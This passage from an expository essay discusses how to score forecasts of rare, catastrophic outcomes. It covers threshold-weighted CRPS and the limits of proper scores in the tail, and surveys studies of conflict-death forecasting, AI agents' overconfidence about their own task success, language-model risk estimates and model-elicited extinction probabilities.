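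∫ v(x) (G(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The threshold-weighted CRPS sets its weights by threshold, not by the outcome y, so it scores every case at every threshold. As with the ordinary CRPS, forecasters get the best expected score at each threshold by reporting the probability they believe, so the same is true of the weighted total.

Suppose a developer cares only whether more than 500 attacks get through, so v is 1 above 500 and 0 otherwise. The table gives expected scores when the true chance of a flaw is 1 per cent.

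| Forecast | CRPS, all filters | CRPS, flawed filters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 99% on 10, 1% on 900 | 8.81 | 872 | 3.96 |
| 99% on 11, 1% on 900 | 9.79 | 871 | 3.96 |
| Certain of 10 | 8.90 | 890 | 4.00 |
| Certain of 900 | 881 | 0 | 396 |

The weighting removes the penalty for expecting 11 attacks instead of 10, so the forecaster who expected 11 now beats the complacent one. The alarmist, who is certain of 900, still comes last. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting thresholds above the 95th percentile also restored the correct order. The perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

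A score with zero weight below 500 is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores how the forecast spreads probability below 500. A weight that rises smoothly and never reaches zero avoids this. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, advise that forecast users, not the forecaster, should choose the weight.

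Weighting can't make up for missing events. The complacent forecaster is still only 1 per cent worse than the honest one, and a test of 100 filters has a 37 per cent chance of including no flawed ones, in which case the complacent forecaster wins on every score in this section. Lerch and colleagues found this problem with samples of 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. As they raised the threshold, their tests increasingly favoured a forecast whose tail was too light. They also note that when one of the forecasts is true, comparing ordinary log scores is already close to the most powerful test possible, so weighting can add little.

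### What no proper score can show about the tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove a more general limit. Let G be the true distribution and F one with a much heavier tail. A forecaster reports the mixture M, which gives F a small weight λ and G the rest. If outcomes followed M, reporting M would be at least as good as reporting G:

(1 − λ)S(M, G) + λS(M, F) ≤ (1 − λ)S(G, G) + λS(G, F)

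Since S(M, F) can't be lower than S(F, F), rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)]

The left-hand side is the score gap of M when G is true. If the bracket on the right is finite, the gap shrinks to zero as λ goes to zero. But however small λ is, M still has the far tail of F. So no proper score can guarantee a noticeable penalty for a forecast that is wrong about the worst possible outcome or about how fast the tail decays.

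Suppose a forecast wrongly includes a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths. This error raises the forecast's expected number of deaths by 1,000 but worsens its expected CRPS by only 0.001.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same problem affects variance, since a tiny weight on a distant outcome can change a distribution's variance by any amount while hardly affecting its score. If a mode's weight times the number of cases is well below 1, the data probably contain no outcomes from that mode, and no grading method can recover it. They think scores are still useful for questions such as the chance of exceeding a particular high threshold. That seems right, since with enough filters we can grade forecasts of the chance of more than 500 successful attacks, though not forecasts of the worst outcome that could ever happen.

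### Forecasts of deaths in war

Conflict forecasting has far more resolved cases than AI safety does, and its forecasters already submit whole distributions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams forecast monthly deaths from armed conflict. The organisers wanted distributions because the mean doesn't show the risk of escalation. For instance, a 60 per cent chance of two deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120 both have a mean of 1.2.

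Teams could submit between 15 and 1,000 random draws for each place and month. A set of only 15 draws would usually miss a mode with 1 per cent of the probability. Teams could also submit a single number, which the organisers turned into a Poisson distribution. A Poisson distribution has either one peak or two equal, adjacent peaks, so it can't show a separate mode for escalation.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry, which divided Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 grid cells. One machine-learning model estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell, and another, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many there would be. The forecast therefore gives the mode at zero its own weight, which a tester can grade separately. In the training data, fewer than 0.4 per cent of cells had any deaths in an average month.

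Their models beat benchmarks based on past conflict on almost every comparison, but by tiny margins, as would be expected when so many cells have no deaths. If one forecast is better by one death in the 0.4 per cent of cells with violence and equal elsewhere, its average score improves by only 0.004. The team ran a simulation to interpret the margins and concluded that they probably reflected sizeable differences in quality.

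They also ranked the models country by country. Their own models did clearly better than the benchmarks in years when a country had some violence. The small advantage over all cases is better evidence, because selecting cases by outcome would also favour a model that exaggerates violence everywhere.

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests language models more narrowly, on whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130 per cent of a recent baseline. It uses 310 test cases from five countries, 21 per cent of which escalated. If the baseline is 10 deaths, then 14 deaths and 1,000 both count as "yes", so we can't tell from the answer whether a model foresaw a separate mode for catastrophe.

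### AI systems' forecasts of their own failures

Failed tasks are easy to study because they are common and quick to check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt 100 software tasks and had another copy of the same model estimate the chance of success. After reading the finished work, GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73 per cent on average, when the true success rate was 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 per cent against a true rate of 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 against 27.

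Asking the models to look for bugs before giving estimates reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this seems only to have lowered every estimate by about the same amount. A simple statistical adjustment to the original estimates cut the calibration error further, to 0.01 instead of 0.30.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave each model 32 attempts at each of 189 tasks, so that stated probabilities could be compared with measured frequencies. On the easier set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38. Their Brier scores were 0.21 and about 0.40. On one task from the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B estimated its chance of success at 88 per cent but failed all 32 attempts. By the 3/w rule, those failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 9 per cent.

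The models attempted each task 32 times, so the team could have asked them for a distribution over the number of successes. A model unsure whether it knew some essential command should then have put one mode near 0 and another near 32. The models gave only one probability per task, so nobody could check whether they would have done so.

Developers can also train an agent to predict its failures, but the results need a careful baseline. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that successful and failed attempts differ in length. A forecast based only on the number of steps taken can therefore seem to predict failure. Forecasts made before the first step are a fairer test. In one small test of such forecasts, an untrained model with 7 billion parameters gave a forecast of exactly 50 per cent for every task.

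In automated driving, developers often have a system predict several possible paths for a pedestrian and then measure only the error of the closest one. If one path stays on the pavement and another crosses the road, the system can get a perfect result whatever probability it gave to crossing. This measure can show that a mode is missing, but it can't show that a mode was given the wrong probability, and it doesn't penalise unrealistic paths.

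### Estimates in AI risk models

Researchers who model the risks of AI need many probabilities that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a criminal with an AI assistant could write working ransomware. Human experts are slow and expensive, so some teams now ask language models for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has a model answer as several experts and averages the estimates.

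Averaging experts' estimates of each quantity before multiplying them can understate the total risk. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 1 per cent success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 50 per cent success rate. Multiplying each expert's own estimates gives 0.1 and 500 successful attacks, which average about 250. Averaging the inputs first gives 505 attacks with a 25.5 per cent success rate, or about 129 successes. The distribution of totals has two modes, at 0.1 and 500, and averaging the inputs loses both.

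*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that a language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of human experts' on average, but warns that the resulting estimates of total risk may be systematically too low. Agreement with experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with outcomes, because the experts may be wrong.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, therefore also used quantities with known answers. They hid one of an AI agent's published success rates on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to estimate it from the other results. Over 73 hidden rates from three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated strongly with the true rates (0.91 to 0.98). But the simulated experts' ranges contained the true rate only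 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

In one study, discussion made the spread of simulated experts' answers less informative. Experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 points before they saw a summary of each other's views and by 0.5 points afterwards. Different models given the same expert role still differed by 4.4 points. If real uncertainty had split a panel's answers into two groups, the discussion could have merged them.

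### Claims that nobody can score

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Among 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

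None of these answers can be scored, because the question hasn't resolved. It has no deadline, so "no" could never become final. Even with a deadline, a "no" would favour a forecast of 1 per cent over one of 10 per cent by only 0.095 nats, and after a "yes" there might be nobody left to score the forecasts. The models' agreement isn't much help in judging their accuracy either. Kauk thinks it probably reflects developers' alignment choices and the models' training data, which include published surveys of experts.

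The table compares the main studies by what their design could reveal.

| Outcome | Resolved cases | Measures | Could wrong modes show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in war, by grid cell and month | 13,110 cells over 72 months | CRPS, log score, interval score | Yes, though averages hardly change |
| Success on software tasks | 100 tasks per model | Brier score, calibration error | No, one probability per task |
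| Success on computer-terminal tasks | 189 tasks, 32 attempts each | Brier score, overconfidence | No, one probability per task |
| Agents' success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks | 73 rates | Correlation, average error, calibration error | No, one estimate and a range |
| Extinction or disempowerment | None | None possible | No |

### What can stand in for the missing outcomes?

One substitute is to ask questions that resolve sooner, such as how many attacks will get past a filter next month. These build up a track record quickly, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that existing forecasting benchmarks haven't yet targeted the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

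A good record of forecasting small harms may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting large ones. Statisticians often estimate the chance of an extreme flood from ordinary floods by assuming that the tail continues smoothly. A separate mode breaks that assumption because it usually has a separate cause. For example, we can't estimate how often filters have the flaw by counting the attacks that get past sound ones.

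Controlled tests can supply the rare cases. If a developer puts the flaw into half of 200 filters, a tester gets about 100 flawed ones instead of the two expected at a natural rate of 1 per cent. That is enough to grade forecasts of how many attacks get through a flawed filter, and to check whether an AI system can tell flawed filters from sound ones. The tester has to tell forecasters that half the filters are flawed, or those who honestly forecast a 1 per cent chance of a flaw will score badly. The test can't show how common the flaw is in real filters, so it can't check the weight that forecasts give to the small mode.

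Known frequencies are also less useful for systems unlike those already tested. In one benchmark that Lorenz and Fritz used, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasts about the next generation of AI usually also concern systems that are better than any seen before.

Consistency checks don't require outcomes. The chance of more than 500 successful attacks can't be higher than the chance of more than 100, and risk shouldn't fall when attackers get a more capable assistant. The language model's estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* failed a similar check. Its estimates of total risk sometimes fell as the AI became able to do harder tasks, while the human experts' estimates rose steadily. A tester can also repeat a question to see how much the answers vary. When Kauk asked each model five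 times, only about half of the variation in single answers came from differences between models and their settings, and the rest from chance differences between runs.

If a set of estimates fails a consistency check, at least one of them is wrong. Passing is little evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who gives every disaster zero probability would also pass.

Lorenz and Fritz add a check on whether estimates respond to evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimated and true success rates on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The estimates had evidently depended on knowing which agents were involved. But measuring that correlation required true success rates. For a disaster that has never happened, a tester can see whether new evidence changes the forecast, but not whether it does so by the right amount.
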